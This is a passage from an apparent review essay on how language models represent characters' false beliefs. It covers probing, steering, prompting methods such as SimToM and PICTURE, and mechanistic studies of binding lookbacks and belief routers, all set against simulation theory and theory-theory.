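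For Noor's story, the model's own view is best defined as what the model would output about the pitcher right after the story. A truth direction measured on facts about Paris is only indirect evidence of that output.

### Two labels for the same statement

Zhu and colleagues call the two labels in their probing experiment "oracle", for whether a statement is true in the story, and "protagonist", for whether the character believes it. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, probes could predict the oracle label from many attention heads throughout the network except in the first layers, and the most accurate heads were in the middle. Most heads did no better than guessing on the protagonist label, but a small group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

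The two labels are not equally hard to compute. For Noor's story, they come out as follows.

| Noor and the swap | Statement: the pitcher contains | Oracle | Protagonist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sees it | almond milk | true | true |
| Sees it | oat milk | false | false |
| Misses it | almond milk | true | false |
| Misses it | oat milk | false | true |

The oracle label depends only on the statement, so a probe could get it right by checking whether the statement matches the latest change in the story, without any information about what Noor saw. The protagonist label depends on both the statement and what she saw, and a probe with only one of these would do no better than chance. This is an exclusive-or pattern, which no weighted sum of "the statement says oat milk" and "Noor saw the swap" can produce. A linear probe can therefore recover Noor's view only if the model has already combined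 the two. This makes the middle-layer heads better evidence of belief tracking than the much larger number of heads that carry the oracle's view.

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the comparison on the residual streams of 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families. Accuracy on the oracle label rose to nearly 100% within the first layers. Even the smallest Pythia, with 70 million parameters, reached 95%, which suggests that predicting this label requires little understanding of the story. Accuracy on the protagonist label started low and rose in the intermediate layers. It was also higher in larger models, reaching about 80% for Llama-2-13B but only about 60% for Pythia-12B, which was trained on far less text. Fine-tuning on instructions and human feedback raised protagonist accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in Llama-2-7B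 but very little in Llama-2-70B.

Based on the table, the model's own view may appear in earlier layers than Noor's because combining two pieces of information takes more layers than reading one. The order doesn't necessarily mean that the model settles its own view first and then adjusts it for Noor. Goldman's version of simulation theory also predicts a different order. On his account, the model first concludes from Noor's inputs that the pitcher contains oat milk, whereas the oracle's view is that it contains almond milk.

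Bortoletto and colleagues also tested whether their probes were just memorising. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored at chance, and probes restricted to a small number of the directions in which activations vary most kept most of their accuracy. In Pythia, accuracy on the real labels was too low for the comparison with shuffled labels to mean much. These controls make it unlikely that a large probe succeeded by memorising. They cannot show which property of the story a successful probe detects, so a probe could still be predicting the oracle label by the easy route.

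Changes to the prompt affected the probe's accuracy on the protagonist label much more than on the oracle label. Protagonist accuracy generally fell when the researchers put ten random tokens before the statement, added an irrelevant statement from another story, or specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, although this last change should have helped. It rose when they stated Noor's initial belief outright. Oracle accuracy stayed high throughout, at about 95% even with the irrelevant statement. A representation of Noor's belief falls short on coherence if ten random tokens can disturb it, but the probe may also fail because the tokens moved the information to directions it had not learned.

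### What steering shows about overlap

Zhu and colleagues tried steering Mistral along several directions, and the most effective, the joint direction, doubled its accuracy on false-belief stories. This direction comes from a third probe, which sorts each statement into one of the four rows of the table above, and it points towards the last row, where the statement is true for the character and false in reality. The researchers also steered along the directions of the two separate probes and repeated the tests on DeepSeek-7B-Chat. "Both" is the share of scenarios in which the model answered both the true-belief and the false-belief versions correctly.

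| Direction | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Towards protagonist | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| Away from oracle | 84% | 49% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 44% |
| Joint | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

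Pushing Mistral's activations along the protagonist direction produced no useful improvement, though it should have helped if the model represented Noor's view separately and answered from it. Pushing away from the oracle's view did help, so information about the real situation was affecting answers about the character. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a strong oracle signal overpowers the weaker protagonist signal. In simulation theory, this would be a quarantine failure, in which the model's own view affects the one it attributes.

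There is also a less interesting explanation. The protagonist direction means "true for Noor" whether the statement concerns oat milk or almond milk, so adding it does not favour either answer. Moving away from the oracle direction does favour one, because in these stories the statement that is false in reality always describes the original state of affairs. The joint direction may add to this effect. Each row of the table is a unique pairing of a statement with what Noor saw, so the joint probe can succeed on heads that carry those two facts separately, without combining them into a belief. Its direction could then amount to "the original state, and she missed the change", which would favour the correct answer to false-belief questions.

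DeepSeek's results fit this explanation well. The joint direction raised its false-belief accuracy by 27 points, but the share of scenarios where it got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%, and random directions gave 40%. Steering mostly made DeepSeek more likely to name the original state, whether or not the character had seen the change. Mistral, however, improved at telling the two versions apart, from 31% to 58%, so a simple bias cannot fully explain its results. Directions from the belief task also carried over to new tasks, raising Mistral's false-belief accuracy from 30% to 40% when the question was what the character would do next.

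Bortoletto and colleagues got better results with a different vector, the average difference between the activations for positive and negative completions of the same stories. It raised Llama-2-13B-chat's accuracy from 84% to 97% on true beliefs and from 56% to 94% on false ones. The vector must do something other than push answers towards the original state, since that would have hurt the true-belief answers. They describe it as the direction of taking another agent's perspective, but because it comes from contrasting completions, it might represent something more general, such as "the answer this story supports". Applying the vector to questions about the pitcher itself could distinguish these interpretations. A perspective-taking vector should make those answers worse by pulling them towards Noor's belief, while a more general one should leave them unchanged or improve them.

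### Whose view is the oracle's?

The oracle label records what is true in the story, but Zhu and colleagues write that the oracle probe reads the model's "own belief status", and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise takes the result to show a distinction between self and other. Zhu and colleagues never asked Mistral what was in the pitcher. All three tasks they gave it concern the character's beliefs or actions.

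A reader can know what is true in a story without believing it. The model could likewise represent "true in this story" much as it represents "true for Noor", as one more perspective it can report. The truth direction does not help separate this from what the model believes, because the probes that Ying and colleagues fitted to other kinds of truth also classify fictional truths as true, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

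This matters because simulation theory makes a claim about the process behind the model's own answers. If the oracle is just another character who knows everything, components shared between the oracle and the protagonist would show only that the model handles two characters alike, which theory-theory also predicts.

Researchers could better separate the model's own view from the truth of the story by asking the model the plain question after each story and labeling the statements by its answer, even when it is wrong. If the model wrongly says that the pitcher contains oat milk, a probe for its own view should match that answer, while a probe for the truth of the story should not. Ying and colleagues used this kind of label to study sycophancy. They recorded the model's answer to a science question, added a user with a stated opinion, and counted a lie only when the model changed its answer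 to agree with the user. Nobody seems to have used such labels for the oracle and protagonist probes, so it is safest to call the oracle's view the story's view rather than the model's.

### Do different agents get separate subspaces?

A model that tracks several agents could store its information about each in a separate subspace or mix it all together. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beliefs in Feedback*, using small transformers trained on symbol sequences from simulated agents that react to one another. Each agent has a hidden state that changes with the symbols it receives and affects the ones it sends. In this study, a "belief" is the probability distribution that an ideal observer would have over an agent's hidden state after seeing the sequence so far.

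Ehrlich and colleagues proved that an observer who sees every symbol can keep a separate distribution for each agent without losing information, provided the agents' states start out uncorrelated. In one of their setups with three agents, a single table of all the combinations of states needs 728 dimensions, while three separate tables need 24 in total.

The trained transformers did use separate subspaces. With two agents, linear probes recovered the beliefs about each almost perfectly. Replacing the belief about one agent with a counterfactual one, while leaving the other alone, closed about 98% of the gap to the predictions an ideal observer would make from the edited beliefs. Such edits had no effect for some other pairs of agents. Separation also broke down when the researchers hid one agent's actions. The ideal observer's beliefs then became entangled, and it took 27 dimensions on average,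 rather than 16, to account for 95% of the variation in the transformers' activations.

These results do not apply directly to Noor. In the study, both sets of beliefs belong to the observer, and neither agent is wrong about anything the observer knows, so nothing corresponds to a pitcher that contains almond milk in one view and oat milk in the other. The study shows that training can favour separate storage when this takes up less space. But in Noor's case shared storage may take up less space, because her view and the story's view use the same vocabulary of milks and pitchers, and one set of representations could serve both.

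### Why measures of overlap disagree

Researchers can measure the overlap between two views in several ways. The most direct is the angle between two probe directions, usually in the form of its cosine:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

A value of 1 means that the directions coincide, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Adarsh and colleagues compared truth directions for the same statement with and without a supporting or conflicting passage in the prompt. The two directions were nearly at right angles in the early layers and closest in the middle layers, but they never coincided. They differed more when the passage contradicted the model's stored knowledge. Adding a passage is enough to separate the directions even without a second agent, so a gap between the direction for the model's own view and the direction for Noor's does not by itself indicate separate machinery.

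The plain cosine also counts every dimension equally, although activations vary a lot along some dimensions and hardly at all along others. Suppose probe a has weights (1, 3) and probe b has weights (1, −3). Their cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which makes them look opposed. But if the first dimension has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, the first determines nearly every classification and the two probes mostly agree. Weighting each product by the variance gives (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. Ying and colleagues used the full version of this correction, which also accounts for correlations between dimensions. The corrected cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred from one kind of truth to another, compared with 56% for the plain cosine.

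Researchers can measure how much the representations of the two views overlap by fitting a probe to one view and testing it on the other, but BigToM's labels make this test uninformative. In a balanced set of stories, a perfect oracle probe agrees with the protagonist label on every true-belief item and disagrees on every false-belief item, so it scores exactly 50% however the model stores the two views. A fairer test would fit a probe on stories in which nobody touches the pitcher, then apply it while the model answers a question about Noor's false belief. If the probe's output were "oat milk", the model would be representing the attributed content as it represents plain facts.

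Probes can also transfer poorly between settings that share a general truth direction. In the sycophancy results, probes for other kinds of truth missed the lies, but a probe fitted to all the data did well. A probe picks up a mix of general and specific directions, and the specific ones can worsen its performance elsewhere. Transfer well below chance shows that a probe still separates true statements from false ones, but with the labels reversed. This happened when Ying and colleagues told the model to speak as a dishonest person, so that true statements went against expectations. A probe fitted to that setting scored 0.28 on ordinary truths, where chance is 0.5.

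Counting shared heads is the coarsest measure of overlap. Zhu and colleagues found that some of Mistral's middle-layer heads carry both the oracle's view and the protagonist's. But a head's output has many dimensions, and the two views can be orthogonal within it, in which case they overlap by heads but not by angle. Two different heads can also write to the same direction in the residual stream, where later layers cannot separate their contributions. None of these measures shows whether the model uses the shared part to answer. Testing that requires interventions, such as those Steele and colleagues use to separate a stored value from the choice of whose view to read.

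## How a character's evidence is selected as the altered input

A model that simulated Noor would first have to replace its own evidence with hers. Someone can make this replacement in the text by writing out a version of events from Noor's side, or the model can make it inside its network as it reads the original story. Researchers developed the text-based methods first, mainly to raise scores on theory-of-mind tests.

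### Deleting what the character missed

*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces SimToM, a prompting method based on simulation theory that uses two separate prompts. In the first, the model reads the story and lists the events the character knows about. In the second, it receives only those events and the test question. If the filtering works for Noor, the second prompt includes her filling a pitcher with oat milk but leaves out the swap to almond milk. "What does Noor believe is in the pitcher?" then has the same answer as "What is in the pitcher?", and the model has no conflicting information to quarantine.

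The table shows GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on false-belief questions from BigToM and from ToMi, an older benchmark of template-based stories like the one about Sally and Anne.

| Method | BigToM | ToMi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain question | 41.0% | 67.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| SimToM | 70.5% | 81.0% |
| Both SimToM steps in one prompt | 50.8% | 58.8% |
| SimToM with three examples of filtering | 90.5% | 85.5% |
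| Story filtered by people | 96.0% | 96.0% |

When annotators filtered the stories, GPT-3.5 came close to solving both sets of questions, so most of its mistakes with SimToM probably came from its own filtering. Putting both steps in one prompt lost much of the gain on BigToM and did worse than the plain question on ToMi. Although that prompt told the model to imagine being the character, it often answered with what was actually true rather than what the character believed. The single-prompt version is the SimToM variant closest to the unprompted case, because a model that reads Noor's story without special prompting also has the almond milk in its context throughout.

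SimToM is also not a pure simulation. The question "Which events does Noor know about?" is about Noor's mind, and answering it takes some knowledge of how people come to know things. In describing theory-theory, Wilf and colleagues give an example of such knowledge, the "Law of Sight", on which people with normal vision see whatever is in front of them and unobstructed. A method that uses a principle like this to choose the input, and ordinary reading for the rest, is closer to Nichols and Stich's hybrid.

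Deleting events only helps if the character knows less than the reader. When Wilf and colleagues tried 30 questions about real-world texts, GPT-3.5 sometimes had to add to the story instead. In one case it correctly inferred from a passing mention of studying that someone who hadn't answered a message might have been busy with schoolwork. In another it based a detailed perspective on a premise it had made up.

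The filtering often fails even in simple stories. In *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) checked GPT-3.5's filtering on 50 false-belief questions from ToMi. The model kept events the character had missed in 18% of them and dropped events the character knew about in 30%. In one story, Liam leaves the front yard while a radish is in a crate, and Owen then moves it to a bottle. GPT-3.5's filtered version contained only Liam's arrival and departure. With no information about the radish, the model answered "bottle".

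Jeon and Lee's method, PICTURE, has the model write out what the character does and doesn't know, then reason to an answer without deleting any of the story. On BigToM's false-belief questions, PICTURE raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 86%, compared with 70% for SimToM. The newer Qwen3-8B scored 95% with PICTURE and 74% with SimToM. Gemma 3 12B scored 93% with PICTURE, but SimToM did worse than the plain question (68% against 76%). Adding a deletion step to PICTURE lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy.

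The models did better when told "Liam does not know that Owen moved the radish" than when given a filtered story. The statement is a fact about Liam, which is the kind of input a reasoner would use under theory-theory, while a filtered story is the kind a simulator would use. The result is only weak evidence for theory-theory, since even a perfect simulator would fail if someone deleted the wrong events from its input. But it undercuts any argument that simulation must suit language models because SimToM works.

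### Starting the answer in Sally's shoes

Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, write the first sentence of the model's reply, "Let's put ourselves in Noor's shoes", and let the model continue from there. This technique, called prefilling, leaves the story unchanged. It is milder than rewriting the story in the second person, which would put the model itself in Noor's place.

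Shinoda and colleagues tested the method on ToMATO, which contains conversations, and ToMBench, which contains short narratives. Both ask about beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. Llama-3-8B improved from 55% to 67% on ToMATO and from 49% to 59% on ToMBench. Much of this gain came from reasoning before answering, since starting the reply with "Let's think step-by-step" was enough to reach 64% and 55%. The larger Llama-3-70B gained only about two points on each. The researchers chose these benchmarks because the state of the world doesn't change in them, so the results are weak evidence about cases like Noor's.

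When the sentence referred to "others' shoes" instead of naming the character, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 63% to 29% on ToMATO and from 63% to 43% on ToMBench. The paper concludes that the name guides the model's reasoning. However, another nameless version, "shoes of others", scored 16% on ToMATO, below the 25% expected from guessing. The new wording must have disrupted the answers in some cruder way, so the comparison can't show that the model was taking the named character's position.

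Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the gains. On ToMBench, the replies that began by putting oneself in the character's shoes were slightly shorter than the step-by-step ones. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that making OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reason for longer lowered their performance on theory-of-mind tasks.

### Why a prompt cannot reveal the default

SimToM's success shows that a model can carry out something like a simulation when told to, but not that it does so on its own. The researchers supply the structure that simulation theory attributes to the mind by separating the altered input from the question and removing the conflicting evidence. In the second prompt, the model only has to read a short story correctly. Prefilling leaves more for the model to do, but it also adds an instruction that an ordinary question lacks.

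A model may also have an ability that it often doesn't use. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that Llama-3.1-8B identified a character's mental state 99.4% of the time on the SimpleToM benchmark but correctly predicted the character's behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Reminding the model of the mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%. A researcher who saw only the results with reminders would overestimate how well the model predicts behaviour without them.

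Asking a model about a perspective can make it less likely to use that perspective. In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a director faces the model across a table of numbered blocks, and a partition hides the largest block from the director. The director says "move the largest block", which should mean the largest one the director can see. Asking the model beforehand which blocks the director can see made six GPT models choose the hidden block more often, by 12 to 88 percentage points. The models mostly reported the director's view correctly but seem to have interpreted the request from their own viewpoint. Guo and colleagues note that in an earlier version of the task, the same kind of question had the opposite effect, raising correct moves from 12% to 59%. Either way, the question changes the process that researchers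 want to observe.

### How a model looks up who saw what

Prakash and colleagues studied that process by examining the models' internal workings. In their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Unless the text says that one of them can observe the other, each knows only what is in their own container, and the correct answer to a question about what they think is in the other is "unknown". The analysis covered Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which all answered more than 80% of the questions correctly both with and without a sentence saying that one character could observe the other. Most smaller models could not do the task reliably. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 35% without the sentence and 9% with it.

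Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B, the model reaches "coffee" in four steps:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the positions of the characters and containers hold ordering identifiers, which mark each one as the first or second of its kind. Bob and the bottle are first, and Carla and the cup are second.
2. By layers 33 to 38, copies of these identifiers have reached the drinks. The position of "coffee" now holds an address, "second character, second container", along with the drink's own identifier, "second drink".
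3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their identifiers move to the last position, where they serve as a pointer. An attention head matches the pointer to the address at "coffee" and brings back "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model matches "second drink" to the same identifier at "coffee" and retrieves the word itself. This is the answer lookback.

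The intervention that turned "coffee" into "beer" or "tea", depending on the layer, is evidence for the last step. To test the binding, Prakash and colleagues used a second story with the same two sentences in reverse order, so that Carla, the cup and the coffee came first. They copied the vectors at "coffee" and "beer" from this story to the same words in the original. Although only the order differed between the stories, the answer about Carla's cup changed from "coffee" to "beer". The effect was strongest in layers 33 to 38.

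Another experiment swapped the identifiers at the characters and containers. The answer changed to the other drink when the researchers froze the vectors at the drinks, but not reliably when they let the model recompute them. The account predicts this because, without freezing, the pointer and the address change together and still match. Models may use more than order for such lookups. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes two more mechanisms, one that finds an item through the name it goes with and one that points directly to the item.

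### How the model adds what Bob observed

With the sentences "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." added to the story, the right answer to what Bob believes the cup contains changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third lookup, the visibility lookback. The model gives the sentence about who can observe whom its own identifier, keeps one copy there as an address, and moves another to the question as a pointer. When the two match, the model retrieves information about the character Bob observed.

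One experiment tested this by copying vectors from a story in which one character could observe the other's action into a story in which he couldn't, then checking whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of a drink.

| Where they copied the vectors | Layers at which the answer changed |
| --- | --- |
| The visibility sentence | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer | After 31 |
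| Both | After 10 |

Between layers 24 and 31, copying the address or the pointer alone didn't work, but copying both did. That fits a lookup in progress, because changing only one would leave the two mismatched.

The researchers are less certain what the lookup retrieves. The intervention worked less well when they stopped the visibility sentence from drawing on earlier sentences, so they speculate that the lookup retrieves Carla's ordering identifier, which the model then uses to find the coffee.

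The other two models gave similar results. Llama-3-70B also showed signs of the mechanism on BigToM, which includes false beliefs. In a story with the same two milks as Noor's, copying in the last position's vector from an unrelated story changed the answer from "almond milk" to "oat milk", the milk mentioned first. Swapping the vectors at the sentence that says whether the character noticed a change could also flip the answer. But the subspaces that held this information differed between the two datasets, so the model may repeat the same procedure in different places rather than use one general mechanism. With three characters and three containers, none of the models consistently solved the questions that depended on who could observe whom.

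### A chosen input or a rule about seeing?

The visibility lookback does part of what simulation theory requires. It uses a record of who saw what to determine which part of the story affects the answer about Bob. On this reading, the model selects Bob's evidence and then applies its ordinary retrieval to that evidence.

But the same results would follow if the model were applying a rule that seeing leads to believing. Psychologists have long treated this as something children have to learn about minds. *CogToM* (2026), a benchmark based on developmental psychology, includes it under the name "percepts-knowledge links", the understanding that someone who can't see or hear something may not know about it. A model could represent that Bob sees Carla, apply the rule, and retrieve the coffee. If the lookup does supply Carla's identifier, the rule seems the more natural explanation, because the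 model would be answering a question about Bob using Carla's entry, without needing to reconstruct the scene as Bob sees it.

The prompt also favours the rule. Prakash and colleagues told the models that characters form beliefs only by performing an action or observing it, and that the answer should otherwise be "unknown". Their results show how a network can apply a small theory of mind that it has been given, but a model without those instructions might attribute beliefs differently.

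The stories about Bob and Carla also don't require an altered input in the full sense. Each container is filled only once, so Bob's belief about it is either correct or missing. In Gordon's terms, the model has to disconnect a fact but never has to replace it with an "as if" fact. The BigToM stories do require that replacement, but the model can copy the answers from the text.

A character who sees something and still gets it wrong would make a better test. Suppose Noor glances into the pitcher after the swap. The simple rule predicts that she now believes it contains almond milk. A model working from her evidence, a white liquid in the pitcher she filled herself, should predict that she still believes it is oat milk. A rule that people believe what they can recognise could give the same answer, but applying it would require knowing whether Noor could tell the two milks apart by sight.

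An interchange intervention could settle whether the model reasons from an altered input or applies a rule about believers, which its behaviour leaves open. Researchers would run the model on the story in which Noor misses the swap, then copy what the visibility step retrieves into the model's run on a plain question about whether the cappuccino is safe for the customer with the nut allergy. If that information is an altered input, the model's ordinary reasoning should use it, and the answer should change from "unsafe" to "safe". If it only records that Noor didn't see the swap, for use by a rule about believers, the answer should stay "unsafe".

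## One store for values, separate selectors for whose view is read

Once a model works out what a character believes, it has to keep that belief separate from the facts and give the right one when asked. In July 2026, Steele and colleagues published an account of how models do this, based on short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." After each text, the model completes one of three prompts. "Anna thinks the cup is" calls for "blue", "In fact the cup is" calls for "red", and "The cup is" doesn't specify whose view to give.

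The main tests used the base models Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Base models tend to repeat the last colour they read, so the researchers randomised the order of the two sentences and started with a few solved examples worded differently from the test items. The models then gave Anna's colour 90% to 98% of the time when asked about Anna, and the real colour 97% to 100% of the time when asked about reality.

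Steele and colleagues found that these models store beliefs and facts in the same format and select between them when the question arrives. A model could instead store them in different formats, so that the blue in Anna's belief would be a different kind of item from a real blue.

### The value slot

The researchers first used distributed alignment search at the position of the colour word, where they fitted a small subspace that controlled the model's answer about Anna. They then applied the same subspace to the answer about reality, without refitting it, and also did the reverse. They scored the result as

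transfer = (c − r) / (o − r),

where o is how often the subspace changes the answer it was fitted to, c is how often it changes the other answer, and r is how often a random subspace of the same size does so. A score of 0 means that the subspace does no better than a random one on the other question, and 1 means that it works as well there as on its own.

The value slot is the subspace shared by belief and reality. Transfer between the two was 0.95 in Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 in Mistral-7B and 0.87 in OLMo-2-7B. The result held at five layers between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through Qwen2.5-7B, and also when the texts described materials instead of colours.

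The value slot may be little more than the model's representation of which colour word it has read. The model has just read a colour word at that position, and "blue" is the same word in both sentences. The subspaces fitted to belief and to reality also share a core of three dimensions, and telling apart the four colours used in the texts takes at most three dimensions.

The position also contains information about whose colour it is. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe perfectly distinguished colours in belief sentences from those in reality sentences in layers 1 to 28. This is expected, because "Anna believes" or "In reality" comes earlier in the sentence. The interventions support the narrower claim that the directions controlling which colour the model names do not also control whose view it reports.

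### Stated and inferred beliefs

Anna's belief is stated in the text, but people usually have to infer someone's beliefs from what that person saw. Steele and colleagues tested this kind of inference with stories such as "Anna paints the cup blue. Ben paints the cup red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben." The model then completes "Carol thinks the cup is".

Subspaces fitted to stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones, and vice versa, with transfer between 0.74 and 0.97 in the base models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, transfer was 0.89 from inferred to stated beliefs but only 0.47 in the other direction. The researchers suggest that instruction training added something specific to inferred beliefs. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct did not show this asymmetry.

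The two kinds of belief depend on different parts of the text. Changing which painter Carol saw switched the answer to the other colour in about 99% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B. Adding a sentence about who saw what to a text that stated the belief outright left the answer unchanged in every case in the Qwen models and in 95% of cases in Mistral-7B.

The answers of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller commercial model, also depended on both what the text said a character believed and what she saw. If the text stated her belief about an object's colour and she then saw someone paint it another colour, the model switched to the new colour 91% of the time. If she didn't see the object being painted, the model kept the stated colour 84% of the time. If the text restated her belief after she saw the object being painted, the model always went back to the stated colour.

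Steele and colleagues conclude that stated beliefs go directly into the slot, while inferred ones arrive through a lookback like the one Prakash and colleagues described. Their evidence for the lookback comes from editing the text, so it shows that the answer depends on what Carol saw but doesn't identify the components responsible. The correct colour is also written in every story, so the model has to work out which colour Carol saw but never has to draw a conclusion that the text leaves out, such as whether Noor thinks the cappuccino is safe.

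### The router

The model still has to choose between Anna's blue and the real red, and it does this at the last position of the question. To find out how, the researchers took part of the activations from a separate text, such as one saying that someone believes a bowl is green. They copied this part into the last position of "The cup is", which the model would otherwise complete with "red". The model should now say "green" if the copied part contained a colour, or "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, if that part selected whose view to report.

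Models from all three families always said "blue" and never "green". A corresponding subspace from a text about reality changed answers about a belief to the real colour just as reliably. These subspaces are the routers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router fitted to "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced".

The belief and reality routers are nearly orthogonal, and neither can perform much of the other's function. The table compares these results with those for the slot.

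| Measure | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value slot: transfer between belief and reality | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Router: largest share of its effect when used for the other view | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Steele and colleagues also erased each router while the model processed an ordinary text, without copying in anything else. In OLMo-2-7B, erasing the belief router reduced accuracy on questions about Anna from 95.6% to 0%, and erasing the reality router reduced accuracy on questions about reality from 100% to 2.2%. In both cases the answers shifted towards the other view. Erasing a random subspace or a router fitted for a different position made almost no difference. Accuracy collapsed in the same way in Qwen2.5-7B, from lower starting points of 60% and 77%.

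On this account, quarantine consists of selecting the right colour when the question is asked, with no barrier around Anna's belief that the cup is blue. It fails if the model selects the wrong colour. When the prompt is just "The cup is", the models give the real colour 75% to 100% of the time. That resembles Gordon's default, in which facts are not tied to any person and an interpreter has to do something extra to treat someone else as mistaken.

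The erasure results fit Gordon's default less well. Without the reality router, the model completed "In fact the cup is" with Anna's colour. If the model reported reality whenever it selected no other view, it should still have given the real colour. The text introduces the fact with "In reality", so the model may treat reality as another labelled source. Erasing the same router before "The cup is" would test the default better, but Steele and colleagues don't report doing this.

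The researchers also extended the account to beliefs about beliefs. In a typical text, Ben wrongly believes that the cup is blue, Anna knows that it is red, and the model has to say what Anna thinks Ben believes. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a value slot fitted to ordinary beliefs also controlled these answers, with transfer of 0.90. Transfer from beliefs about beliefs to ordinary beliefs was 1.00. By contrast, the routers for a belief and for a belief about a belief had no effect on each other's answers in Qwen2.5-14B. Each finding comes from a single model.

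### Paintings, the past and possibilities

A cup can also have a different colour in a painting, at an earlier time or in a hypothetical situation. Formal theories of meaning treat these cases separately because they follow different logics. For example, if the cup is blue in a painting, it doesn't follow that anyone believes it is blue. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier proposed instead that they all involve the same operation in language, opening a "mental space" where things can differ from reality.

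Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested which of these views better describes language models. A typical text gives a cup one colour in reality and another in a painting, then ends with "Consider the cup." At the final word, they fitted a subspace that made the model answer with the colour from the alternative context. They then applied it to other kinds of context without refitting, in tests that covered belief, painting, time, hypotheticals and possibility. For dreams, films and reported speech, they only read colours from the model's activations.

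The transfer index in the table uses the same formula as before. Random subspaces changed the answer in 28% to 38% of cases.

| Model | Answers changed in the fitted context | Answers changed in other contexts | Transfer index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 100% | 92% | 0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.71 |

All three scores are above 0.7, the threshold the researchers set in advance as evidence of a shared mechanism, although some repetitions in two of the models fell slightly below it. Results for belief were similar to those for the other contexts. The main exception was subspaces fitted to paintings, which transferred less well than the rest.

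Routers for beliefs and paintings can replace one another, whereas those for belief and reality cannot. Steele and colleagues suggest this is because the routers for beliefs and paintings share a part that separates both contexts from the default, reality. But each text contained only two colours, one real and one not, so a selector for "the colour that isn't real" would work in every such context.

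Texts with more than one unreal context support this simpler explanation. In some, the researchers contrasted what Alice used to believe with what she believes now. The routers for her past and present beliefs did not affect each other's answers, although they again shared the value slot. The researchers found the same pattern when a belief contained a painting. They describe this as the model creating a new router for each new context, but they acknowledge that the fitting procedure isolates whatever distinguishes the two options. Researchers could test whether models treat beliefs and paintings alike by putting a belief and a painting with different colours in one text, then checking whether the belief router selects Anna's colour or the painter's.

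Some of the transfer may also come from copying colours rather than selecting them. The fitting procedure rewarded the colour from the source text, and copying along a single random direction produced that colour in about 58% of cases. Steele and colleagues checked for this in the painting router by using a source text with a different colour. The model mostly output the painting's colour from the text it was reading, and output the source text's colour in at most 13% of cases. They don't report this check for every pair of contexts in the transfer test.

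The contexts also differ in how their values reach the output. For each attention head, the researchers calculated how much it directly raised the score of the painting's colour and of the real colour. In all three models, the top eight heads for one colour did not overlap with the top eight for the other. So although the contexts share a slot and largely share a router, they don't share the whole path to the answer. If beliefs behave like paintings here, this is a small problem for a version of simulation theory in which the model reuses every component of the ordinary route. It matters less for the central prediction, because these heads only deliver a colour already given in the text.

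### False beliefs and outdated photographs

A photograph taken before a change can be outdated in the same way as Noor's belief, but describing what it shows requires no understanding of minds. Psychologists therefore use outdated photographs as a control for false-belief tasks. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, Sahin (2026) applied this comparison to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using matched prompts that varied the agent's belief, the state of the world and the correct answer.

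Sahin found attention heads in the middle layers that track whether an earlier representation still matches the world. Interventions showed that these heads affect the answer whether the representation is a belief or a photograph. A separate group of heads in later layers retrieves the answer. This division resembles the one between router and slot, although nobody has shown that the heads she found produce the routers.

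The middle-layer heads would be hard to explain as machinery specifically for understanding minds, and they aren't obviously machinery for simulation either. A photograph involves no reasoning, so the model has nothing to simulate beyond what the photograph shows. A simulator also wouldn't need to compare Noor's belief with reality to reason from her position, though the comparison could help determine when it should set its own view aside. Sahin suggests that models solve these problems with a general mechanism for detecting that a representation no longer matches reality.

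### The effect of "thinks"

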